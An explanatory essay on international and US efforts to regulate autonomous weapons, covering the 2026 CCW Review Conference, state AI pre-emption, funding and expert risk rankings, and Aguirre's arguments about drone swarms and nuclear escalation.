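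Rules on child safety come mostly from national and state legislatures. Since January 2026, California has required companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. The companies must also remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to a machine. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 gives online platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images that a victim reports, including AI-generated ones.

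Data centres come under energy and planning law. An EU directive makes owners of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment publish information about their energy use every year, but exempts those that serve only defence or civil protection. The exemption is one reason outsiders don't know how much of AI's electricity use is military. Governments deal with wealth concentration mainly through general tax, competition and labour law. In countries that have adopted it, the 15 per cent global minimum tax applies to large multinational groups whether or not they sell AI.

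The US Defense Department governs its own autonomous weapons mainly through an internal policy, Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each target. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces start using them. Guns like Phalanx, which defend ships or bases under an operator's supervision, don't need this review, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it for urgent military need. The department can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress, although a 2023 law requires it to notify the defense committees of any change within 30 days.

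### How the CCW got to its 2026 decision

International rules on autonomous weapons depend mostly on the CCW. At its previous review conference, in December 2021, a majority of countries wanted to open negotiations on binding rules. Human Rights Watch mainly blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for preventing this. The conference agreed only to hold ten days of meetings in 2022, if there was enough money for them, to consider proposals and "elaborate" possible measures.

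In 2023 the parties gave their group of experts the more specific task of formulating the elements of an "instrument", without deciding whether it would be a treaty. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, told a preparatory meeting that the experts met formally for 30 days over three years and worked from a draft he first put forward in 2024 (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). Under the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), no passage had consensus until the whole text did, so a state could reopen almost any passage as late as the last night.

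Some did. Negotiators finished during the night of Friday 4 September 2026, according to Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026). They agreed on a description of autonomous weapons, on the need for human control and judgement to comply with the law, and on measures to reduce risk and keep people accountable. But Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among them and lists what the group removed:

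- references to the design and development of weapons
- all international law other than the laws of war
- ethical considerations
- predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

Some of these losses may be smaller than they sound. In den Bosch said the final text still has measures for various stages of a weapon's life and requires that people can understand its use and expected effects. Narrowing the scope to the laws of war is more serious for anyone who shares Asaro's worry about police and border guards, because those laws apply only in armed conflict.

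The meaning of "human control" also remained open. According to a UN transcript, Turkey's delegate stated for the record at the experts' last session that the text creates no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct human control. The United States also wanted flexibility on human judgement, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. This fits the word "appropriate" in the US directive. Russia's delegate told the preparatory meeting that states should decide for themselves how to exercise control, that existing law was enough, and that autonomous weapons could make war less harmful to civilians. He also said that discussing them outside the CCW would be counterproductive. Russia can block any decision in the CCW, so it has an obvious reason to prefer that forum.

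### The Review Conference

Before the conference opened on 16 November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that it start negotiating binding rules. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots wanted states to finish a protocol (an additional treaty under the CCW) within a year. The United States suggested that any negotiations should take five years, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, published before the final deal.

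On the first day, Russia objected to the presence of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, which forced the delegates into informal meetings. Head Topics reports that on Thursday Russia's delegation repeatedly demanded changes to the draft report, including to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons. According to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian report, diplomats accused Russia of acting in bad faith but said the Americans had looked for a statement everyone could accept. On the last day, Egypt's delegation shouted at the conference president because the meeting had excluded several states that aren't parties to the CCW.

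The conference ended on Saturday 21 November with a mandate for the experts to "elaborate" an instrument during 2027 and 2028. In 2028 they are supposed to recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The conference president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante* (2026) therefore overstates the mandate when it describes it as opening formal negotiations.

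The 2021 decision also used the verb "elaborate", but states were then to elaborate "possible measures", which could have meant a list of good practices. The new mandate is progress because they are now to elaborate an instrument, with a deadline. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement, although Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. In Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), Stop Killer Robots calls the mandate "watered-down". The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and wants a binding instrument that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest.

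Around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The position of several European countries is less clear. Antena 3 reports that European and NATO states, including Ukraine, supported a new protocol or were willing to consider one, as were China and Iran, but it also lists Britain, France, Germany and Turkey among those that preferred a non-binding agreement. Both statements could be partly true. France, for example, was trying to win support for a mixture of binding and non-binding measures, so a journalist could put it on either side.

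### Would more attention have produced a treaty?

A majority of governments supported a treaty on autonomous weapons, although the size of that majority depends on what one counts. This suggests that other AI harms did not distract them from the issue.

| Date | What the figure counts | Number of states |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Had called for new international law | 40 |
| August 2026 | CCW parties ready to negotiate from the experts' draft | 66 |
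| September 2026 | CCW parties supporting a move to negotiations | 70 |
| October 2026 | Voted for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee | 163 |
| November 2026 | Expressed support for a treaty at the Review Conference | more than 95 |

The August figure comes from Stop Killer Robots (2026), which also counted the supporters in September and November. The 163 votes are the most impressive number, but they probably represent the least demanding form of support, because a General Assembly resolution doesn't oblige anyone to sign a treaty. Many of those states also have no say in the CCW's decisions, since only 128 states are parties to it. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against the resolution, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026).

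That vote took place in the First Committee, which deals with disarmament, so it should be compared with the committee's vote a year earlier. That earlier vote was 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The full Assembly then adopted the 2025 resolution by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). Comparing the committee's 163 votes in favour with the Assembly's 164 in 2025 would wrongly suggest that support had slipped.

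So the CCW lacks consensus more than attention. Guterres, the Pope and the Red Cross had all demanded binding rules, and the 70 CCW parties that supported negotiations in September made up 55 per cent of the total. But the CCW decides by consensus, so one determined opponent can block the rest. More public concern wouldn't have stopped Russia from objecting to observers.

Concern could still have some effect on a government that has to win elections. The United States voted for the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, under President Biden, and against the one in 2025, under President Trump. The 2023 text was much less demanding, so the votes aren't strictly comparable, but American opposition isn't as fixed as campaigners sometimes fear.

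Supporters can also try to avoid the veto. Under Article 8 of the CCW, a majority of the parties can call a conference on an additional protocol, but the conference would have to adopt it in the same manner as the original treaty, which in practice means by consensus. Negotiating through the General Assembly would avoid that problem, and Anews reports that before the Review Conference, Stop Killer Robots had identified the Assembly as a possible forum if consensus failed. Governments have gone outside the CCW twice, to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Russia and the United States joined neither treaty, and in 2025 five European countries close to Russia decided to leave the landmine ban because they feared an attack. If the main producers of autonomous weapons never join a treaty, it might mostly restrain countries that weren't going to build many.

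The Review Conference was supposed to examine how countries are applying the CCW and its existing protocols, which cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, but it never did. Anews reports that Nakamitsu was disappointed, given the number of conflicts and civilian casualties. She blamed procedural disagreements. Delegates who spend days arguing about who may attend have less time for every subject on the agenda, so the missed review doesn't show that autonomous weapons displaced older ones.

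### The bargain over state AI laws

American politicians have come closer to trading one AI harm against another in a dispute over pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. After the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in May 2025, two Republican senators, Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, worked out a five-year version. It would have exempted state laws on children's online safety, as long as those laws didn't place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Blackburn abandoned the compromise a day later, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete the moratorium.

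The exemption amounted to a deal in which child-safety campaigners would keep most of their own rules and stop defending other people's, such as state rules against discrimination by hiring software. Opponents of the moratorium doubted that the exemption would protect children's laws, because a company could argue that almost any rule was a disproportionate burden. By helping to defeat the moratorium, they also saved state laws unrelated to children. This is nearly the opposite of what one would expect if concern for children distracted politicians from other AI harms, since the deal should then have been attractive.

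Many state officials, including Republicans, objected to losing their powers whatever the subject, so child safety does not deserve all the credit. The 99 to 1 vote does not show how many senators were thinking about chatbots.

Supporters of pre-emption later improved the offer. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws, except those on child safety and most of those on data-centre infrastructure. A president can't repeal state laws by order, so this was a plan for a bill. The offer is cleverer than the first because it gives campaigners for two of the most popular causes a reason not to oppose it.

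Harms can compete even when there is plenty of time and money, because campaigners can lose allies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 senators oppose pre-emption because of children, 15 because of data centres and 10 because of discrimination, with no overlap. Together they can easily defeat it. If the first two subjects are exempted, only 10 opponents are left, although nobody has become less worried about discrimination. Real senators have several reasons at once, which makes such a coalition harder to split.

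Autonomous weapons aren't part of this trade, since states such as California can't regulate the Pentagon's drones. But weapons and pre-emption nearly ended up in the same bill in late 2025. Republican leaders considered adding pre-emption to the annual defence bill, where Congress also writes its requirements for military AI, but dropped the idea in early December. If they had gone ahead, an argument about state chatbot laws could have used up time and goodwill that members needed for provisions on weapons. Sharing a bill is probably the most realistic way for autonomous weapons and child safety to compete in Congress, but there is no evidence yet that either has lost anything by it.

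### Money and researchers

Erich Grunewald tested whether the distraction claim holds for institutions in *Attention on Existential Risk from AI Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI* (2023). He examined new policies, online searches, the social media followings of campaigners on present harms, funding for their organisations, and parallels from the environmental movement. He found some reason to think that attention to extinction risk hadn't reduced the attention or resources given to present harms.

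Grunewald himself considered none of the five kinds of evidence conclusive. He wrote about a year after the release of ChatGPT, when interest in AI was growing. In a boom, a cause can gain money while getting less than it would have without a competing cause. His analysis is now mainly useful as history, and it has little bearing on weapons because it was about harms like algorithmic bias and job losses.

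Later evidence is mixed. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also announced a new team at the institute to work on criminal misuse, including AI-generated child sexual abuse images. The institute, which has limited staff, did shift its priorities, and child safety gained. But ministers made that choice partly for political reasons, so it is hard to attribute to a shortage of staff alone.

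Philanthropic money for present harms has meanwhile grown. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for AI in the public interest. In October 2025, Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations, promised $500 million over five years for areas including democracy, education, work and security. On the AI safety side, Open Philanthropy, then the largest foundation in that field, offered about $40 million for technical research in February 2025. These figures don't show which cause receives more money, because the first two are promises across many subjects, while the third is a single round of grants and excludes spending by government institutes and the companies' own safety teams.

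There doesn't seem to be a public total for spending on efforts to control autonomous weapons, so their share of funding is uncertain. It is probably small, because much of the work is diplomacy, legal research and campaigning, which cost far less than running experiments on large models. Governments spend far more on building autonomous systems than foundations spend on restraining them. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy in the 2026 financial year, 134 times the yearly average promised by Humanity AI, although the request covers many systems that never select a target.

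Even a reliable figure for autonomous weapons' share of funding could mislead, because the share can fall while the amount rises. Suppose a foundation spends $10 million on AI, with 20 per cent going to work on the risks of autonomous weapons. Three years later it spends $30 million, with 10 per cent going to that work. The share has halved, but the grants have grown from $2 million to $3 million. To decide whether another harm had taken money from work on weapons, one would have to know how the foundation would otherwise have used the extra $20 million. If a donor gave it specifically for research on superintelligence, that research took no money from work on weapons.

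Competition is more likely within an organisation that works on both. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against autonomous weapons and uncontrolled superintelligence, can spend unrestricted donations on either cause. In 2021 it received a cryptocurrency donation worth about $665 million, so money has probably not been its main constraint. The two causes may compete more for staff time.

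Money sometimes limits the diplomacy directly. In 2022, the CCW's ten days of meetings depended on whether the parties could pay for them. A foundation's grant for chatbot research does not affect that budget.

### Two complaints about crowding out

One complaint is that fear of superintelligence draws attention away from autonomous weapons, which are already killing people. Another is that autonomous weapons draw attention away from the rest of military AI, including software that recommends targets or supports nuclear command. Both complaints get some support from Dubber and Lazar's criticism that AI safety researchers concentrate on a future superintelligence and military ethicists on physical weapons.

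The timing of the diplomacy doesn't fit the first complaint very well. On 1 November 2023, Britain opened its summit at Bletchley Park on the dangers of the most advanced AI models. On the same day, the First Committee approved its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Support in the committee was almost the same in 2026, though superintelligence had become a much bigger political subject in those three years. Votes are a crude measure of attention, and ministers who attend a summit on advanced AI have less time for autonomous weapons. Still, disarmament ambassadors and AI safety researchers mostly do different jobs, so neither group can take much from the other.

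Fear of losing control of AI may even have helped the push for rules on autonomous weapons. In a reaction to the Review Conference quoted by ABC Color, the ICRC argued that such rules are urgent because AI systems could act beyond the control of those who develop, test or use them. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute and is better known for warning about superintelligence, was among the harshest critics of the outcome. The United States also reported that Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that same week, according to Antena 3. The United States still resisted a binding treaty.

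The second complaint is more plausible, because the same delegations and small group of disarmament specialists have to cover both autonomous weapons and military AI in general. The two subjects have received unequal treatment. The CCW's experts had 30 formal days on autonomous weapons and have now received two more years. The General Assembly's 2025 resolution on military AI in general provided for informal exchanges in Geneva, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

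That imbalance is hard to justify by the scale of present use. Antena 3 reports that Israel and the United States have used AI-based targeting systems in tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran, while there are very few documented strikes in which a weapon chose its own target. The first figure calls for caution because Israel disputes how journalists describe its software, and a strike "using AI" may involve anything from a ranked list of targets to a faster way of searching files. But most of these tools are decision-support systems, so a treaty that covers only weapons that select targets by themselves would not restrict them, even if an officer approves each recommendation in a few seconds.

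An unequal split of time doesn't prove that discussing autonomous weapons left less time for the other subjects. Governments introduced the broader military AI resolution in 2024, after years of talks on autonomous weapons, and those talks may have made it easier to raise the wider subject. The General Assembly also wasn't obviously short of time. In 2025 its First Committee dealt with autonomous weapons, military AI and AI in nuclear command, and still finished a day early.

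Government opposition explains the slow progress better than competition between the harms does. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes two of the three texts, one on military AI in general and one on nuclear command. The United States, Russia and Israel voted against both in the full Assembly. The nuclear resolution, which demands human control over the command of nuclear weapons, passed by 118 to 9, with Britain and France also voting against it. Another 44 countries abstained, compared with 5 on the general resolution. The governments that opposed the nuclear resolution or abstained had time to vote on it but declined to support it.

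## How high should autonomous weapons rank among AI harms?

Apart from landmines, weapons that choose their own targets have caused few documented deaths, so they rank low among AI harms when judged by the damage done so far. The case for ranking them high depends mostly on forecasts of the harm they could do later.

### What 272 experts expected

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing one another's anonymous answers and reasons. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, before the strike in Zaporizhzhia, and 214 experts completed all of them.

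The experts estimated how severe each risk within their own expertise would be over the next five years by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels. The scale covers ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial losses and damage to democracy. Between 1 and 99 deaths count as "substantial", the middle level, and 100 to a million count as "severe". The top level, "catastrophic", means more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm that is harder to count, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

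The experts did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies would take no new measures against AI risks, and then assuming that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". Under the first assumption, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The table shows the most relevant risks.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | Chance with pragmatic measures | Fall in percentage points |
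|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 10 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 9 |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 7 |
| Environmental harm | about 17% | 12% | about 5 |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 8 |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 10 |
| Inequality and unemployment | probably 11–19% | 11% | probably 8 or less |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. "Competitive dynamics" are races that lead companies or states to release unsafe systems. The 17 per cent for environmental harm comes from a trade-press article, PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, which misreports another of the study's results, so the figure may be unreliable. The range for inequality is an inference from its absence from Saeri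 and colleagues' list of the largest falls, which were 8 to 10 points.

A minister who wants to know which risk is worst if nobody acts can use the first column of figures, where weapons and cyberattacks come second and environmental harm is around fourth. If she wants to know which risks would still be dangerous after sensible precautions, environmental harm ties for first with weapons and dangerous capabilities. If she wants to know where precautions would reduce the danger most, competitive dynamics tie for first, despite having one of the lowest starting figures in the table, and environmental harm is near the bottom.

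A risk that starts higher has more room to fall, which could explain some of this. Dividing each fall by its starting figure corrects for that and hardly changes the order. The chance of catastrophe falls by 58 per cent for competitive dynamics, 43 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks, and about 29 per cent for environmental harm.

Small differences in the table mean very little. The 95 per cent confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15.1 to 27.5 per cent, and the one for power centralisation from 12.1 to 24.8, so the 3-point gap between them could easily be due to chance. Only 34 of the experts claimed expertise in environmental harm. The falls are differences between two sets of guesses, and each expert may have imagined different precautions.

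People who specialise in a risk may exaggerate it, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that domain experts often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Another question in their survey partly avoids this problem, because every expert saw all 24 risks and chose up to three that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 per cent, ahead of power centralisation with 23.5. So the category ranks near the top however the experts express their concern.

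### What the categories hide

The 21 per cent forecast is for a category that includes malware and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as autonomous weapons, so an expert could have given a high number by thinking only about engineered viruses.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the chances of catastrophe from each kind of weapon add up to 21 per cent. If autonomous weapons account for half of that, they have a 10.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and would rank around eighteenth on the list. If they account for a tenth, the chance is 2.1 per cent, lower than for any of the 24 risks. But comparing one kind of weapon with whole categories would be unfair, since splitting any other category would push its parts down the list too.

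The category could also leave out some of the harm that autonomous weapons do. If a dictator used them to replace an army that might disobey him, an expert might count the result under power centralisation. An expert might also count a rushed arms race under competitive dynamics.

The definition of catastrophe causes a different problem, because it treats a million deaths and $100 billion in losses as equally bad. That implies a value of $100,000 per life, while American regulators use more than $10 million. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after experts in a pilot test pointed out that some risks already cause more damage than that every year. Cybercrime is one example. Online theft alone could therefore make "weapons and cyberattacks" count as catastrophic, even if autonomous weapons killed no one.

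The study has no separate category for harm to children. It lists child sexual abuse material as one example of "toxic content", alongside profanity and hate speech, and the shorter definition on the study's website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, omits it. A chatbot that draws a teenager into a harmful relationship would probably fall under "overreliance and unsafe use", and fake sexual images of a classmate under "fraud and scams". Overreliance came twentieth by severity but eighth when experts picked their main concerns, so many of them seem to care about something the severity scale doesn't measure. On the scale for physical harm, 50 teenage suicides would be two levels below a catastrophe. Someone who thinks harm to children is especially bad, or that companies could easily prevent it, can accept all the study's numbers and still put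 child safety first.

Saeri and colleagues also didn't ask the experts to separate the risk that AI adds from the risk that would exist without it. A reader of *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*, a summary of the study on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked whether the probabilities would change much if they covered every source of risk. If the chance of a catastrophic war were 5 per cent without AI weapons and 6 per cent with them, the weapons would have added one percentage point, even if armies used them throughout the war.

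### The worst harm and the next dollar

A donor has to decide where her money will do the most good, not which harm is worst, and the two questions can have different answers.

Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, often multiply three factors:

- scale, or how much good it would do to solve 1 per cent of the problem
- tractability, or what percentage of the problem people would solve if they increased the resources for it by 1 per cent
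- neglect, or by what percentage one more dollar would increase those resources.

Suppose a common disease kills 100,000 people a year and already gets $1 billion in funding, while a rare one kills 10,000 and gets $1 million. Suppose also that increasing the funding for either by 1 per cent would prevent 0.1 per cent of its deaths. A gift of $10,000 increases the common disease's funding by 0.001 per cent and prevents a tenth of a death a year on average. The same gift increases the rare disease's funding by 1 per cent and prevents ten deaths, a hundred times as many, even though the rare disease kills only a tenth as many people.

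Tractability could reverse the result. If the rare disease were so hard to treat that the extra 1 per cent prevented only 0.0005 per cent of its deaths, the gift would save a twentieth of a life, and the common disease would be the better choice.

A lack of funding doesn't by itself make controlling autonomous weapons a good cause. The work is probably neglected compared with cutting data centre emissions, since governments and donors already spend heavily on clean energy. But that isn't a reason to fund it if another million dollars of campaigning wouldn't change the mind of any government that blocks a treaty. The Delphi study can't settle this, because Saeri and colleagues asked how dangerous each risk was and who should deal with it, but not which measures would work or what they would cost.

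### Aguirre's case

To kill enough people to cause a catastrophe on the Delphi scale, autonomous weapons would probably have to carry out huge massacres or help start a much larger war. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (2020) that they could do both. He also argues that controlling them would help governments learn to control more powerful AI. He mainly wants to prohibit small weapons that hunt people, and isn't worried about guns that defend ships.

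Aguirre counts a weapon as a weapon of mass destruction if it lets one person kill many people with very little support. A general who wants to kill 100,000 people with rifles needs an army, but with a large enough swarm of autonomous drones he might need only a few technicians. Aguirre assumes that each drone costs $100 to make and that half succeed, which comes to $200 per death, and he doubles that to cover delivery. At $400 per death, killing 100,000 people would cost $40 million, and he thinks the drones could plausibly fit in a 40-foot shipping container. Because the drones could pick out victims by uniform, face or ethnic group and leave buildings intact, Aguirre expects people to be more willing to use them than nuclear weapons.

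A sceptical commenter on the essay replied that $100 drones could fly only about 100 metres, and that longer-range ones cost several hundred or several thousand dollars. At 20 kilometres an hour, a swarm would need half an hour to fly 10 kilometres from its container. By then the first explosions would have alerted people, most of whom would be indoors anyway, and the drones would soon run out of power. The commenter also thought that only a state could build hundreds of thousands of them.

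Aguirre answered that this assumed attackers would improve more slowly than defenders. He accepted that small states were a greater danger than terrorists, but pointed out that states sell weapons and lose control of them.

The war in Ukraine has weakened the objection about range, since small drones hit Zaporizhzhia from Russian positions at least 14 kilometres away. It also suggests that $100 is too low an estimate, because the computer alone in each of those drones cost several times that. Matt Lerner, who heads research at Founders Pledge, a charity for entrepreneurs who want to give money away, estimates in *What happens when war gets automated?* that Ukraine's drones can kill a Russian soldier for about $1,000. At that price, 100,000 deaths would cost $100 million, which many governments could afford. But human pilots choose the targets of most of these drones, so the figure is weak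 evidence of the cost per death for an autonomous swarm released on a city. Both armies have launched millions of drones without causing anything like the massacre Aguirre describes, partly because jamming and netting stop many of them.

Lerner also cites the forecasting site Metaculus, where users see a 75 per cent chance that "slaughterbots" will kill more than 50 people outside a military conflict before 2035. Fifty deaths would be horrifying, but 50 is one twenty-thousandth of a million. The charity had earlier cited a Metaculus question on whether an autonomous weapon would assassinate someone by 2025, and none did.

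### Escalation and arithmetic

Escalation contributes far more to Aguirre's estimate of expected deaths than swarms do. Commanders want their weapons to be predictable, but an enemy can exploit predictable weapons. Each side therefore has a reason to make its weapons less predictable and faster, until they react to one another in ways that nobody foresaw or has time to stop.

Aguirre compares the soldiers that machines could save with the people a nuclear war would kill. Let N be the number of soldiers who would die in an ordinary war, and M the number of people who would die if it turned nuclear. If P₁ is the chance of that with human soldiers and P₂ the chance with autonomous weapons, the expected deaths are N + P₁M with soldiers and P₂M with machines, assuming the machines save every soldier. The machines cost more lives than they save if

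(P₂ − P₁) × M > N.

If using autonomous weapons in place of soldiers saved 50,000 lives, and a nuclear war would kill a billion people, the weapons would cause more expected deaths than they prevented if they added more than a 1 in 20,000 chance of nuclear war.

Aguirre also calculates an expected death toll. Estimates of the chance of nuclear war between major powers over the next few decades range from about 0.5 to 20 per cent, and he assumes that such a war would kill between 1 and 7 billion people. If autonomous weapons made it a tenth more likely, they would cause between 500,000 and 140 million deaths on average.

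The sceptic made a similar calculation for the other side. Wars involving states were killing about 87,000 people a year, so if automation prevented a quarter of those deaths, it would save about 650,000 lives in three decades. The sceptic conceded that this wouldn't make up for a tenth more risk of nuclear war, but thought that estimate was too high. Leaders have less reason to retaliate when an incident destroys only machines. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, President Trump called off an air strike, saying that killing 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

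If nuclear war has a 10 per cent chance of happening and would kill 4 billion people, both middling values, its expected toll is 400 million deaths. Autonomous weapons would have to raise the risk by only 0.16 per cent of its present level to cancel out the 650,000 lives saved. If they lowered it by the same amount, they would save another 650,000. Nobody can measure an effect that small, or even be confident of its direction.

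The sceptic also asked how autonomous weapons could make escalation more likely while seeming safe to the people who use them. Leaders can misjudge the risk. A president may order a small drone strike, expecting no retaliation, and then find that the other side's weapons have already responded. This makes Aguirre's mechanism plausible, but doesn't show how often it would happen. His arithmetic is a good reason to study escalation, but it isn't a reliable estimate of how many people autonomous weapons will kill.

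### A rehearsal for governing AI

Aguirre also thinks that governing autonomous weapons is good practice for governing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Both involve secrecy, military rivalry and systems that may behave unpredictably. Most international AI bodies avoid military questions because these make agreement harder, so diplomats get no practice with the disputes that would matter most in a race to build AGI. Aguirre considered autonomous weapons the easiest place to start because they were unpopular and few companies made money from them.

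The sceptic doubted that anyone had learned much about AGI from the landmine ban, and expected arms companies and defence ministries to resist more as the weapons became more useful. Aguirre preferred the comparison with the 1972 convention on biological weapons. But the Soviet Union signed that convention and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, which makes it a less encouraging precedent. Aguirre agreed with another reader that countries can fail to cooperate even when they know they would all be better off if they did, because each fears the others will cheat.

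Events have tended to support the sceptic on this point. These weapons are now much more useful than they were in 2020, and the countries with the most advanced armies still oppose a binding treaty. The negotiations have probably given diplomats useful experience, but their failure would set a precedent too, by showing that a few powerful governments can refuse limits on military AI with few consequences.

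### Nuclear weapons and the main military powers

If nuclear war accounts for most of the expected deaths, it may be better to work on nuclear weapons directly. In *Military Artificial Intelligence as Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (2022), Matthijs Maas, Kayla Lucero-Matteucci and Di Cooke think that swarms are worrying but unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near term, because production limits and costs make them uncompetitive with existing weapons of mass destruction. They see much greater potential for catastrophe in the combination of military AI and nuclear weapons, and describe six ways in which AI in, around or directed against nuclear forces could make escalation more likely.

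Relying on AI for early warning of a nuclear attack could be dangerous. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that American missiles were on their way, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. An officer who had come to trust an AI system that was nearly always right might have believed the warning. A treaty on autonomous weapons wouldn't cover such a system, because it doesn't select and attack targets itself. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, argues that talks on autonomous weapons can't address every risk from military AI, whatever they produce.

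Christian Ruhl reaches a similar conclusion in Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, which he wrote in 2022 to advise donors. He considers the field neglected even though killer robots are well known, because the largest organisations concentrate on humanitarian harm and few people study accidents, escalation or excessive trust in machines. He also thinks a formal ban isn't the most tractable solution. He recommends that donors focus on strategic risks, meaning those that affect the chance of nuclear war or war between great powers. He also recommends focusing on the few states most likely to build the weapons, perhaps starting with talks between two of them.

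Ruhl favours confidence-building measures, agreements such as hotlines or advance notice of exercises that make accidents and misunderstandings less likely without banning a weapon. According to its report *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, the charity Founders Pledge gave $100,000 to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, to explore an agreement on incidents between autonomous weapons. After a workshop on the subject, one person remarked that people had probably spent more hours that day on confidence-building measures for such systems than in all the years before. If that is even roughly right, the work was extremely neglected, and a small grant could make a noticeable difference.

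Lerner cites one success, the public agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi to keep humans in control of the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Founders Pledge had funded dialogues between Americans and Chinese before the agreement. The charity has an interest in believing that its grants worked, and the two leaders might have agreed anyway. But the agreement covers a subject where Maas and his co-authors see much more potential for catastrophe than in swarms.

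### The case for a ban

Many people who want a ban argue from principle rather than from forecasts. In 2018, thousands of scientists and engineers signed a pledge declaring that "the decision to take a human life should never be delegated to a machine" (reprinted in the World Economic Forum's *These tech leaders have signed a pledge against killer robots*, 2018). A ranking by expected deaths gives that principle no weight, because it counts a death the same whether a machine or a soldier made the decision to kill. Anyone who accepts the principle has a reason to support a ban even if swarms never kill more than a few hundred people, though they may still think other harms are worse.

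There is also a practical case for a ban. Confidence-building measures work best when two governments both want to avoid a war that their machines might start. They do nothing for villagers whose own government has bought a swarm to use on them, or for a small country whose neighbour intends to attack. A prohibition is at least meant to keep such weapons from being available. The sceptic's remark that only an industrial power could build hundreds of thousands of drones supports a ban, because a treaty would have to restrain a limited number of governments and manufacturers rather than every terrorist who could build drones in a workshop.

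A ban also needn't cover every autonomous weapon. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes a proposal that would prohibit some and put limits and requirements on the rest, though states still disagree about which belong in each group. Aguirre would start with weapons that are easy to abuse and give major powers little military advantage, and leave most missile defences alone. He thinks anything less than an international agreement is unlikely to do much about the dangers he describes.

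The weakest part of his proposal is now the claim that major powers would give up little military advantage by renouncing small drones that hunt people. That was reasonable in 2020, but Russia and Ukraine have since made small drones central to their war. A ban would also be hard to verify, since a software update could turn a legal stock of piloted drones into a swarm. It would still make open sales and training riskier for a government's reputation, and an army that had never practised with a swarm might use it badly.

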